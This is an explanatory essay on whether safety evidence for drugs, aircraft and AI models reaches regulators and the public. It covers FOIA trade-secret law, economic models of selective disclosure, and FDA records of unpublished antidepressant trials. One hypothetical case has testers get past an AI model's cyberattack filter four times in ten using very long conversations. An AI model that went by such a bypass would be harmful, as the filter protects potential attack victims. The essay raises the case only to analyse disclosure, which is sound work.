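# Safety evidence shown to regulators and safety evidence shown to the public

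## Who sees safety evidence, and what each of them decides

Safety evidence is the test results, trial data, incident records and analyses that bear on whether a product is safe. The company that develops a medicine, an aircraft or an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually runs or pays for most of the tests, so the company has the evidence first. Governments require developers to give some of it to officials. In the United States, drug companies file trial data with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and aircraft makers file design and test documents with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable AI models to report certain serious incidents to the state. Officials keep much of what they receive confidential. Lawyers, doctors and policy researchers have long disagreed about whether officials can protect the public on their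 own or whether other people need to see the evidence too.

A developer first sends safety evidence to the regulator, in an application for approval, a mandatory report or an answer to an inspector's question. Some of it then reaches the public, either because the developer publishes it or because the regulator releases it. Evidence can go missing at either step, so there are four possibilities: it reaches both the regulator and the public, only the regulator, only the public, or neither.

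| | Public sees complete evidence | Public sees a favourable selection |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator has complete evidence | Open record: officials and outsiders work from the same results | Selective public record: officials hold everything, outsiders see the good part |
| Regulator has incomplete evidence | Nearly empty, because officials can read whatever the public can read | Uninformed regulator: the developer keeps material evidence from officials, and usually from everyone else |

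Drug companies filed all their antidepressant trials with the FDA, but many of the unfavourable ones never appeared in journals, so the public record was selective. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) reviews this case for doctors. Boeing misled the regulator itself, the FAA, about flight-control software on the 737 MAX airliner, as Judge Tatel recounts in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023).

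The bottom left cell of the table is nearly empty because the regulator sees published evidence along with everyone else, at least if its staff are paying attention. Documents filed with the regulator are seen only by its staff.

### Ten tests and four failures

In a hypothetical case, a company builds an AI model with a filter that should block requests for help with cyberattacks. It hires ten teams of testers, and each spends a day trying to get past the filter. Four teams succeed, all by using very long conversations, so the failures probably share a cause that engineers could repair.

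A regulator must decide whether to allow the model on the market and on what conditions, while a bank must choose between the model and a rival product. The rival's maker ran ten similar tests and published all ten, including one failure.

Under a selective public record, the company files all ten results with the regulator and publishes only the six good ones. The regulator sees a failure rate of 40 percent and the pattern behind it. It can delay the release until the company repairs the filter, or allow the model only for screened customers. The bank sees no failures in six tests of the company's product and one failure in ten tests of the rival's, so it buys the worse product. This mistake does little harm if the regulator has required a repair. If the regulator instead accepted the weakness and allowed the release, the bank carries a risk it never agreed to, and the rival loses a sale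 because it published its failure.

If the regulator is uninformed, the company files only the six good results, and nobody outside the company knows to ask about any others. The regulator and the bank both see six tests with no failures, and both make the wrong decision. The regulator grants permission without conditions, and the bank buys. The bank may take the permission as further reassurance, although the permission is based on the same six tests.

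The six results are misleading. If the filter fails four times in ten and the tests are independent, the chance of six passes in a row is 0.6^6, or about 4.7 percent. A careful statistician who believed these six were the only tests would therefore consider the true failure rate very unlikely.

### The decisions that depend on each audience

The regulator decides whether a product may go on sale, which warnings it must carry, and whether the developer must recall or change it. Other people make decisions that the regulator does not make for them:

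- Users decide whether to use the product at all, and with what precautions.
- Doctors, and others who choose on someone else's behalf, compare one permitted product with another. Sparks points out that FDA reviewers have the entire body of trial data while the clinicians who prescribe the drugs do not.
- Researchers pool results from several products, repeat tests, and look for harms too rare to show up in a single trial.
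- Insurers decide whether to cover a product's risks and at what price.
- Legislators decide whether the rules are strict enough and whether the regulator needs more money or power.
- Courts decide whether a developer knew of a danger and owes compensation to the people it harmed.
- Other governments make their own decisions on permission and recall, sometimes with no access to the file that the first regulator used.

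Regulatory approval means only that a product met some minimum standard. A doctor choosing among five approved drugs still has to know which works best for a particular patient. Courts and legislators can at least demand documents, but they need some reason to suspect that the documents exist.

Outsiders also have to judge whether the regulator did its job, because the regulator cannot settle that question about itself. In *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, an essay on US disclosure law, the law professor Varadarajan (2024) argues that the public can learn about health and safety risks, and about the quality of an agency's oversight, from company documents in the agency's files. Her examples include the safety data behind a disputed drug approval and the records of injuries at Amazon warehouses. She also cites the legal scholar David Pozen's point that journalists who obtain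 such records often raise the alarm that prompts members of Congress to investigate.

The FDA holds an enormous store of data on whether drugs help or hurt but "releases only a trickle to researchers, doctors, and patients", according to Morten and Kapczynski (2021) in *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*. They want the agency to publish safety and efficacy data without waiting for requests. Egilman, Kapczynski and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency of Regulatory Data across the European Medicines Agency, Health Canada, and the FDA*, describe how companies and regulators, in the United States and elsewhere, historically kept much clinical data confidential. They name the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) among the notable cases that exposed the harm this caused.

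### Received, read, understood, acted on

When a developer answers criticism by pointing out that the regulator had the evidence, this can mean several things. The regulator may have received a document that no official opened. An official may have read it without grasping its importance, perhaps because the four failures were listed in an appendix as "inconclusive results". Or officials may have understood it and decided to do nothing. Proof of delivery settles whether the developer was honest, but not which of these happened.

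People who receive safety evidence may not read all of it, because a file can be very long. Sarepta Therapeutics, a US drug company, applied for approval of Exondys 51, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease of boys and young men. The application ran to tens of thousands of pages, according to Judge Chin (2022) in *Seife v. FDA*. Its two main clinical study reports were about 100 pages each, with thousands of pages of attachments, and both studies followed the same twelve patients.

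Reviewers in five of the FDA's offices and divisions assessed this file and unanimously recommended against approval because of deficiencies in the clinical studies. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, overrode them. One of the reviewing directors appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf, who upheld Woodcock's decision. In September 2016 the FDA granted accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs that treat serious conditions.

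Senior officials may lawfully give more weight than their reviewers do to a fatal disease with few treatments, so an override of this kind does not prove error. But the case shows that a regulator can have all the evidence and still decide against its own specialists' reading of it. Outsiders need the study reports to judge whether Woodcock or the reviewers had the better argument. Charles Seife, a science writer and journalism professor, asked the FDA for them in December 2016 and sued the following May, when the agency had still not produced them. During the lawsuit the FDA gave him more than 45,000 pages with parts of the study reports blacked out, and he challenged those redactions.

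### Legal grounds for secrecy

Companies and agencies usually justify secrecy by citing commercial confidentiality, security or personal privacy. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The exemptions cover all three of these interests and some much narrower ones, such as geological data about wells. FOIA applies only to records the agency holds, so a request will not produce evidence that the developer never filed.

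Privacy and security often justify removing part of a document but keeping the test result. An agency can remove patients' names from trial records and still publish the outcomes, although in a study of twelve people with a rare disease the remaining details may identify someone. In the invented example, an account of how four teams beat the filter would help an attacker, but the count of four failures in ten would by itself help very little. FOIA similarly requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

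Commercial confidentiality is harder to handle because the bad result may itself be what the company wants to keep private. FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and also privileged or confidential "commercial or financial information" that an agency obtains from someone outside government. The older, broader definition of a trade secret, quoted in a Department of Justice guide to the exemption, includes any compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, uses a narrower definition that requires a direct relationship between the secret and the production process. A list of failed tests fits awkwardly into the narrower definition, so in practice much depends on whether the list counts as "confidential" commercial information.

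For 45 years most courts read the word "confidential" narrowly. The Department of Justice's guidance to agencies, *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, traces this reading to the D.C. Circuit's 1974 decision in *National Parks*. The court held that information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of the company that submitted it. In 1992 the same court limited this test to information that companies had to submit. Information they volunteered was confidential if they did not customarily make it public.

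The Supreme Court discarded the harm test in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The *Argus Leader*, a newspaper investigating possible fraud in the federal food stamp programme, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received from the programme. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the amounts. After a two-day trial, a district court found the predictions of competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the amounts. When the department declined to pursue an appeal, the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade group, did so instead. It lost in the appeals court but won in the Supreme Court.

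Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, relied on 1960s dictionaries that defined "confidential" as private or secret, with no mention of competitive harm. Information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Breyer, in a partial dissent summarised in the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests, beyond embarrassment. Gorsuch replied that Congress had sought a balance, and that companies with assurances of privacy will cooperate and supply information that the government needs. This claim about how companies behave is the main practical argument for regulator-only disclosure, meaning disclosure to officials under a promise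 of confidentiality.

The ruling matters most for safety evidence that the law requires a company to file. Before 2019, the developer with four failures in ten could have kept such a filing from a journalist only if disclosure had some prospect of causing substantial competitive harm or making it harder for the government to obtain information. Now the developer can rely mostly on its own habit of keeping such results private.

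Under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, an agency may still withhold exempt material only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. The Supreme Court did not consider the amendment because the newspaper's request predated it. In Seife's case, the FDA and Sarepta argued that the loss of secrecy was itself enough harm. Chin and his colleagues rejected this because every disclosure would then count as harmful, and they required foreseeable harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. Seife still lost, because Sarepta had explained how competitors could use the data to shorten their own research, and his own expert conceded that some of it had a "small incremental value to competitors". The court added that FOIA has no public health exception, so the judges did not weigh the patients' interest against the company's.

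Courts have also begun to ask whether information is commercial at all. In a 2023 dispute over drugs for federal executions, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the risk of bad publicity for a supplier does not make the supplier's name commercial information. A New York court had earlier held that consumers' complaints about Juul e-cigarettes were not commercial. Varadarajan sees such rulings as a way to narrow the exemption again. They seem more likely to make complaints public than test data. The court in Seife's case treated test data as plainly commercial because they concerned the development of a new drug.

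The exemption can even cover a regulator's own analysis. The FAA found more than 100 documents relevant to its decision to let the 737 MAX fly again, and it withheld or redacted most of them, including some of its own comments on Boeing's submissions. Tatel and his colleagues upheld this because the comments would have revealed Boeing's technical data. The passengers' group that brought the case had pointed to public promises of transparency by the FAA and Boeing's chief executive, but the court found them too general to matter. An explicit notice could have changed the result, because under the Department of Justice guidance, information stops being confidential if the agency tells companies before they submit it that it intends to publish it.

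## What economic theory predicts about silence

A company that may lawfully keep a bad test result private must still consider how buyers will interpret its silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that, under certain conditions, a seller cannot gain by hiding bad news because buyers assume the worst of anyone who says nothing. If those conditions held for medicines, aircraft and AI models, developers would publish their safety evidence even if no law required it. Later economists have identified several ways the conditions fail.

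### How silence gives a bad result away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with boxes of apples. The seller knows how many apples a closed box contains, but buyers know only that it holds between zero and 100. The seller cannot lie but may say nothing or something true but vague. A seller with 100 apples will announce the number, since otherwise buyers would pay him only for an average box. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 speaks up too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower number, down to the empty box. Economists call this unravelling.

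A vague statement helps a seller no more than silence does. If a seller says "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers need no past experience of the seller to reason this way. Grossman shows that the reasoning holds even for a monopolist who sells a new product and will never meet the same customers again.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a "persuasion game" in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which data to show a consumer or a regulator. The salesman has a fixed number of findings about his product and can conceal any of them, but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the buyer assumes that any missing finding is unfavourable, and the salesman discloses everything that matters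 to the purchase.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The seller knows the quality of the product, and buyers know that he knows.
- The seller cannot lie, because anyone can check his statements afterwards at no cost.
- Disclosure itself costs nothing.
- Buyers understand the seller's motives and will pay less for a worse product.
- Buyers can tell when the seller has left something out. In Milgrom's words, they can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

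Grossman concludes from this that the government has no reason to require disclosure when it is costless, though he tells readers to treat the conclusion with "extreme caution" when disclosure is costly. He also concedes in a footnote that a disclosure law seems to help when a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask", as with the countless possible defects of a house. But under a broad law, buyers can sue over anything the seller omitted, so sellers protect themselves by disclosing so much that the important facts get lost.

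Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the findings. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown, but cannot tell whether they are slightly worse or disastrous. A regulator with a file as long as Sarepta's is in a similar position if its staff depend on the company's summary.

### Results that nobody knows exist

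In the earlier example of ten tests and four failures, the bank saw six good results and had no reason to suspect that there were more. Milgrom noticed this problem and left it for others, suggesting that they make the number of findings random and impossible for the buyer to verify. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting scholar Ronald Dye used this kind of uncertainty to explain why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. He argued that silence can persist because investors cannot distinguish a manager with bad news from one with no news.

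A simple case shows how much concealment this allows. A product's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. With probability p, the developer has a test result that reveals the quality exactly. A developer without a result cannot prove it has none. The developer wants readers to think well of the product, so it publishes any result above some threshold x and withholds the rest.

Silent developers are therefore a mixture. A share 1−p of all developers have no result, and their products have an average quality of 1/2. A further share p·x have a result below the threshold, with an average quality of x/2. A careful reader who meets silence estimates the quality as

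[(1−p)/2 + p·x²/2] / [(1−p) + p·x].

A developer whose result lies exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so x must equal this estimate. Rearranging gives

p·x²/2 + (1−p)·x − (1−p)/2 = 0,

and the solution is x = √(1−p) / (1 + √(1−p)).

| Chance p that a developer holds a result | Threshold x below which it stays silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
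| 0.1 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

When half of developers hold a result, those with the worst 41 percent of results conceal them. A developer whose product has a quality of 0.1 says nothing, and readers value the product at 0.41. This hurts developers that never ran a test, because readers also value their products at 0.41, although the true average is 0.5. When 90 percent of developers hold a result (p = 0.9), most silent developers are hiding one, but enough have no result that those with the worst quarter of results still benefit from staying silent.

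A seller can hide a bad test result by staying silent if the test is sometimes inconclusive. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a test usually reveals whether a product is good but occasionally gives no answer. The seller announces a good result and stays silent after a bad one, and the buyer cannot tell whether the silence follows a bad result or an inconclusive one.

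Suppose a public list shows which developers have run a test, but not their results. For a developer on the list, p is now 1, so observers can infer a bad result from its silence, and unravelling starts again. Developers not on the list are again valued fairly, at 0.5. Similarly, a bank that knew of ten tests and saw six passes would ask about the other four, and if the company refused to answer, the bank would have good reason to count them as failures.

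The list helps even if many people never look at it. With p = 0.5 and half of all readers consulting it, the threshold falls from 0.41 to about 0.28. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye proves more generally that, for firms sold at auction, the threshold below which a firm withholds information falls as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received any. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) model a share market and find that public information can also lead managers to volunteer more, which they describe as contrary to common intuition.

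But a public list could also discourage testing. The calculation takes p as given, while in practice developers choose whether to test. At p = 0.5, a developer that can hide a bad result expects an average valuation of 0.59 if it tests and 0.41 if it does not. Once every test appears on a list, it expects 0.5 whether or not it tests, so even a small testing cost is a reason not to. A developer may still test to find and repair faults, a motive the calculation does not include. The list is less likely to discourage testing where the law also requires the tests.

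### Readers who give silence the benefit of the doubt

Every threshold in the table assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information decided whether to reveal it, and a receiver then had to act with or without it. The researchers also asked the players to state their beliefs, to see whether mistaken actions came from mistaken beliefs.

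Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted on their own beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out. Dye's explanation does not account for this, because the senders had information to disclose. They withheld it because enough receivers did not treat silence with sufficient suspicion.

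The threshold calculation can include such readers. Suppose everyone knows that the developer holds a result (p = 1), but a share n of readers ignore the silence and assume average quality. The developer then withholds any result below x = n/(1+n). If half of readers do this, developers conceal the worst third of results, and if a fifth do, developers conceal the worst sixth. Publishing the fact that a test exists therefore reduces concealment but does not end it.

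Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when players received no repeated feedback. Buyers of medicines or AI models often lack such feedback too. A doctor who prescribes a drug because of its published trials may never learn of the unpublished ones, and may never see a rare harm among their own patients. Professional readers such as insurers have more practice and more at stake than players in a laboratory game, so the experiment is better evidence about ordinary consumers than about professionals. A VoxEU column on the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. One way would be a label that reads "the company ran this test and did not publish the result".

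### An agency that hides what it learned

The models above include only sellers and buyers, but regulator-only disclosure also involves an agency that chooses what to pass on. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, study this choice in a model with a regulated firm, the agency that oversees it, and Congress, which sets the rules. Congress depends on the agency because the firm knows things that Congress does not, and the agency may discover some of them. If a discovery would lead Congress to treat the firm less generously, the firm has a reason to reward the agency for keeping quiet.

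Suppose Congress's ignorance is worth 100 to the firm. The firm can then offer the agency favours worth up to 100, such as an easy working relationship or the prospect of good jobs later. Congress could outbid the firm by rewarding officials for what they report, but this is expensive. It could also change the rules so that the firm gains less from secrecy. Laffont and Tirole find that institutions respond to the danger of such deals by reducing what interest groups stand to gain. For a regulated monopoly, this means weaker rewards for cutting costs. The firm then profits less from hiding how cheaply it can operate, but it also has less reason to be efficient.

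A public signal reduces the value of an agency's silence to a firm. Suppose that silence is worth 100 to the firm when no one else can reveal a finding. If there is a 40 percent chance that journalists or outside researchers will discover the same fact and publish it, silence protects the firm in only 60 percent of cases, so it is worth 60 and the firm can offer less for it. Officials also risk having to explain why they said nothing. Both effects exist before anyone publishes anything, so outside scrutiny can make an agency more candid even in years when outsiders find nothing. The signal has to come from outside the agency, however. If the public sees only what officials choose to release, hiding a finding from Congress hides it from everyone, and silence is still worth 100 to the firm.

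Laffont and Tirole also find that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, and they measure inefficiency by how much the industry knows that Congress does not. A company that wants Congress to remain uninformed therefore has an advantage over a patients' group that wants Congress informed. None of this requires bribery, and the summary of an earlier version, *The politics of government decision-making*, describes the subject as an agency's potential identification with the interests of the firm it regulates or other groups.

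### When full publication does damage

Publishing everything would stop the agency from hiding its findings, but it can also do harm. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, model a regulator that has tested whether banks can survive a shock and must decide how much to reveal. A bank whose cash falls below a critical level suffers a loss, for example because it cannot pay a debt or because depositors rush to withdraw their money. Each bank owns an asset whose value is partly predictable and partly a matter of luck, and the regulator sees the predictable part. A bank can protect itself from bad luck by selling the asset for a known amount of cash.

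In a simple example, the critical level is 1, half of the banks hold assets with a predictable value of 1.4, and half hold assets with a predictable value of 0.8. The banks do not know which they have. If the regulator publishes nothing, buyers pay the average, 1.1, and every bank is safe. If it publishes every result, the strong banks can sell for 1.4, but nobody offers the weak ones more than 0.8. The weak banks keep their assets, hoping they will turn out to be worth more, and some of them fall below the critical level. Publishing accurate information has removed a form of insurance. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after a 1971 paper by Jack Hirshleifer.

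Silence stops working when the average asset value is too low. If assets are worth 1.2 at strong banks and 0.6 at weak ones, buyers would pay only 0.9 for the asset of an unknown bank, and no bank could protect itself by selling. The best policy in the model is then partial disclosure, in which the regulator gives a high score to all of the strong banks and half of the weak ones. This brings the average value in the high-scoring group to exactly 1, so every bank in it can sell and reach the critical level. Full publication would save only the strong banks.

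The case for secrecy weakens when banks already know their own results, as most developers know theirs. A very strong bank will not sell its asset for far less than it is worth, so the regulator has to reveal more to keep that bank in the market. Goldstein and Leitner find that, under some circumstances, full disclosure is the only optimal policy if stronger banks must end up better off than weaker ones and the regulator may not assign scores at random.

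Unravelling does harm in Goldstein and Leitner's model. A strong bank that could prove its strength would do so without considering the weak banks that depend on the average price, so Goldstein and Leitner conclude that the regulator may be right to restrict what banks reveal. But they assume a regulator that commits to a disclosure rule before seeing any results and cares only about the total benefit to society. An agency won over by the firm it regulates, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, would not fit that assumption.

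Goldstein and Haresh Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, list market discipline of banks and discipline of supervisors among the benefits of publication. Goldstein and Leitner, however, cite research in which publication makes it harder for a regulator to collect information from banks. The Supreme Court relied on a similar claim in the food stamp case.

### Which assumptions hold for product safety

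*Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness* (Jorgensen, Li and Melumad, 2022) notes that researchers have studied whether, what and how firms disclose, but have neglected the choice of audience. Anyone applying disclosure models to safety evidence therefore needs to check their assumptions separately for regulators and for the public.

Dye's assumption fits the public well. A doctor who reads journals cannot tell an unpublished antidepressant trial from a trial that nobody ran. Regulators are better placed because they can require a developer to register its tests in advance and can treat any missing result as a failure. This turns a sceptical reading of silence into a legal rule, so it does not depend on thousands of buyers each drawing the correct inference. The rule still fails if the developer runs tests without registering them.

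Grossman's assumption that buyers can check claims at no cost fits safety evidence poorly. A customer can count the apples in a box after buying it but cannot detect a side effect that affects one patient in ten thousand. A regulator that can demand raw data and punish false statements comes closer to meeting the assumption. Boeing nevertheless misled the FAA, so even for regulators, the assumption that companies cannot lie depends on enforcement.

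Grossman suggests warranties as a partial remedy for claims that buyers cannot check. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, and a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns reveals his doubts about the car. The bank in the earlier example could ask the AI company to pay for any losses when the filter fails. Grossman is surprised that sellers do not offer such cover more often, and notes that he can buy theft insurance but not from the seller of a burglar alarm. Warranties are less useful when failures cause deaths, because money cannot undo them.

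Unravelling also depends on buyers paying less when a seller stays silent. But much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, the patients suffer, but the model's customers may go on paying the full price. The developer then loses little by staying silent, however sceptical outsiders are.

The insurance argument for secrecy applies only weakly to most products. Publication can cause a weak bank to fail, because the bank's survival depends on what other people will pay, but a filter that fails four times in ten fails just as often whether or not anyone knows. Publication also lets users avoid the filter and engineers repair it, whereas nobody in Goldstein and Leitner's model can use a test result to make a bank sounder. The argument is stronger for some products, such as implanted medical devices. If a company publishes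 evidence that a device is defective, insurers may refuse to cover patients who already have one, although those patients also learn that they should see a surgeon.

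## Regulators' files compared with the public record

The FDA holds results that never reached a journal, so its records can show what doctors are missing. Researchers list every trial of a drug that appears in those records, look for each one in the journals and compare the two versions. Reporters have similarly compared the fault reports that medical device manufacturers sent to the FDA with the database that surgeons could search.

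### Why the FDA's file can serve as the full set

Sparks explains that a company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application, state in advance exactly how it will collect and analyse the data, and submit the raw data. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) treat the FDA's records as a "gold standard" in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, because companies must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to win approval. The agency receives the plan before the trial starts, so a company cannot later hide the trial or replace its main outcome with one that turned out better.

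The researchers work from the reviews that the FDA's medical and statistical staff write about each application, which the agency posts online for approved drugs. A review gives the results of each trial and the reviewer's verdict on whether it succeeded on its main outcome. The researchers then look for an article that matches each trial's design, length, drugs and number of patients in each group. Finally, they calculate the drug's effect size from the FDA's reviews and again from the articles. Effect size is the difference between treated and untreated groups divided by the spread of outcomes, which lets researchers pool trials that use different rating scales.

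The reviews are an incomplete record of the regulator's file. Hart, Lundh and Bero (2012), in *Effect of reporting bias on meta-analyses of drug trials*, found blacked-out passages and averages that lacked the measure of spread needed for pooling. They could not tell whether the reviews contained everything in the companies' study reports or a biased selection. The method can measure how selective the public record is, but it cannot detect trials that a company never disclosed to the FDA, because those are missing from both the reviews and the public record.

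### Antidepressants

The best-known comparison is *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews et al., 2008). Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues traced 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

| How the trial appeared in journals | FDA judged it positive | FDA judged it negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|
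| As positive | 37 | 11 |
| As not positive | 0 | 3 |
| Not at all | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 38 | 36 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94 percent) looked positive. The FDA judged 38 of all 74 trials (51 percent) positive. The 23 unpublished trials account for about two-thirds of this difference. If they had been published with their true results, 49 of the 74 trials (66 percent) would have looked positive. The rest of the difference comes from 11 trials that looked positive in the journals but that the FDA had not judged positive.

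The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's reviews, so the journals inflated the drugs' apparent benefit by 32 percent. On a depression scale where patients' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average drug would beat placebo by 3.3 points according to the journals and by 2.5 points according to the FDA's reviews.

All twelve drugs still outperformed placebo, so these results do not show that the FDA was wrong to approve them. They matter more to a doctor choosing among the drugs, because the inflation varied widely, from 0.03 for controlled-release paroxetine to 0.22 for mirtazapine. If two drugs had a true effect size of 0.30 and these gaps applied to them, their published effect sizes would be 0.33 and 0.52, and the doctor would see a large difference between two equally effective drugs.

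Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies and researchers had failed to submit articles or journal editors had turned them down. Sparks reports one defence, from researchers whose trial of low-dose venlafaxine had a negative result and never appeared as an article of its own. They argued that the trial had established how the response varied with the dose, and implied that this was useful to a regulator but did not merit a separate article.

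The 2022 update by Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals reported all of these as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven were published as negative, two were published as positive, and six were not published. Journals accurately reported 47 percent of the negative trials, up from 11 percent for the older drugs. The average effect size was 0.29 in the journals, 21 percent higher than the 0.24 in the FDA's reviews.

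The two negative trials that were published as positive both tested desvenlafaxine. A single article combined them and used a different method of handling patients who had dropped out, which made the combined result statistically significant. The article reported this result in the abstract and at the start of the results section, while the separate, non-significant results began on the fifth page of that section. Turner and colleagues combined the main results the FDA had reported for the same two trials and found an effect size of 0.10, which was not statistically significant.

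The FDA reviewed seven trials of vilazodone, of which two were positive and five negative. Only the two positive trials appeared in journals. The drug's effect size was 0.28 in the journals, 75 percent higher than the 0.16 in the FDA's reviews. For the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, every trial was published accurately, and the effect sizes in the journals and the reviews were nearly the same.

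The size of the gap also depends on which doses researchers count. When Turner and colleagues included only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the effect size was 0.33 in both the FDA's files and the journals. A doctor who prescribes only approved doses might reasonably prefer this comparison, but it leaves out many of the failures missing from the journals, because the FDA approves the doses that succeeded in trials.

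The rules on trial registration changed between the two groups of drugs. In 2004 a committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials publicly registered before they began, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials. These registers work like the public list of tests in the threshold calculation, which in theory leads people to take an unreported result as a bad one. The list of 30 trials fits this prediction. All 22 trials with a registry number appeared in journals in some form, whereas six of the eight without one did not.

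This evidence is weak, however, because the trials without a number may be older, from a time when companies published less. Turner and colleagues think registration probably played a major role, but concede that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have produced much of the improvement without it. They also note that enforcement of the 2007 law was lax, with more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

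Neither study followed patients, so the comparisons show what doctors could read about a drug, but not how many prescriptions would have been different with the full results or whether any patient would have recovered sooner. Both studies also concern benefits. In separate work on the older trials, Turner and colleagues found that journal articles often reported serious adverse events incompletely and in ways that were inconsistent with the FDA's information.

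### When the missing results favour the drug

Antidepressants may be an extreme case. Rising, Bacchetti and Bero (2008), in *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, applied the method to all the drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved in 2001 and 2002. According to *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, a commentary on their study, a quarter of the trials never appeared in journals, and most of these had unfavourable results. Articles about the other trials left out a quarter of the main outcomes. Where the article and the FDA's review disagreed, the article nearly always favoured the new drug.

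*Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* gives an average effect size of 0.47 for published trials of newer antipsychotics and 0.23 for unpublished ones. The unpublished trials tested only two of the eight drugs, so this large difference distorted the overall picture less than the missing antidepressant trials had.

Hart and colleagues then examined how much the missing results affect meta-analyses, which pool all the available trials. They expected that adding the FDA's unpublished data would make drugs look weaker and more harmful. For nine drugs approved in 2001 and 2002, they recalculated 42 published meta-analyses, 41 of them about benefits and one about harm.

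Their expectation about benefits was wrong. Adding the FDA's data lowered 19 of the estimates, raised 19 and left three unchanged. The median change was 11 percent among the estimates that fell and 13 percent among those that rose, but some changes were much larger. For the antipsychotic aripiprazole, the estimated improvement shrank by 53 percent on one psychiatric rating scale and grew by 166 percent on another. The FDA's data also raised the only estimate of harm.

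Articles may leave out minor results for lack of space, whether or not they favour the drug, and the FDA's reviews marked only 11 of the 42 outcomes as a trial's main outcome. In ten of the 42 meta-analyses, the original reviewers had already found and included unpublished data. Nine of these ten concerned benefits, and the unpublished data lowered seven of the nine estimates. Among the other 32 estimates of benefit, 12 fell and 20 rose or stayed the same. The difference may arise because reviewers search hardest for missing data where they already suspect bias.

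The extra data changed few conclusions about whether a drug worked at all. All 34 estimates that were statistically significant in the drug's favour remained so, and four more became significant. A wider survey of such comparisons, *Systematic review finds that study data not published in full text articles*, similarly concludes that missing results seriously threaten meta-analyses but do not always alter them.

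A doctor cannot correct for missing results by reducing every drug's estimated effect by a third, as the antidepressant figures might suggest. Doing so would have made 19 of the estimates in the study by Hart and colleagues less accurate. Selective publication can even hurt the company that practises it, if the omitted results would have strengthened its case.

### Stapler failures that surgeons could not look up

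In the antidepressant studies, evidence was filtered out somewhere between the companies and the journals, but with medical devices the FDA itself kept some of the evidence from the public. Manufacturers have to report injuries and malfunctions to the agency, which published individual reports in a database called MAUDE. From 1997, however, the FDA let some manufacturers file certain reports as periodic summaries that did not appear there. In March 2019, KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed that this "alternative summary reporting" had added at least 1.1 million incidents to an internal FDA database since 2016.

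The programme began as a way to save labour. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who proposed it, told KFF Health News that about 15 staff had to review thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. Under an exemption, the manufacturer sent a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, so reviewers could quickly spot a new problem or a sudden rise in a familiar one. The FDA at first published the list of exempt devices but later stopped. Kessler said he did not know why.

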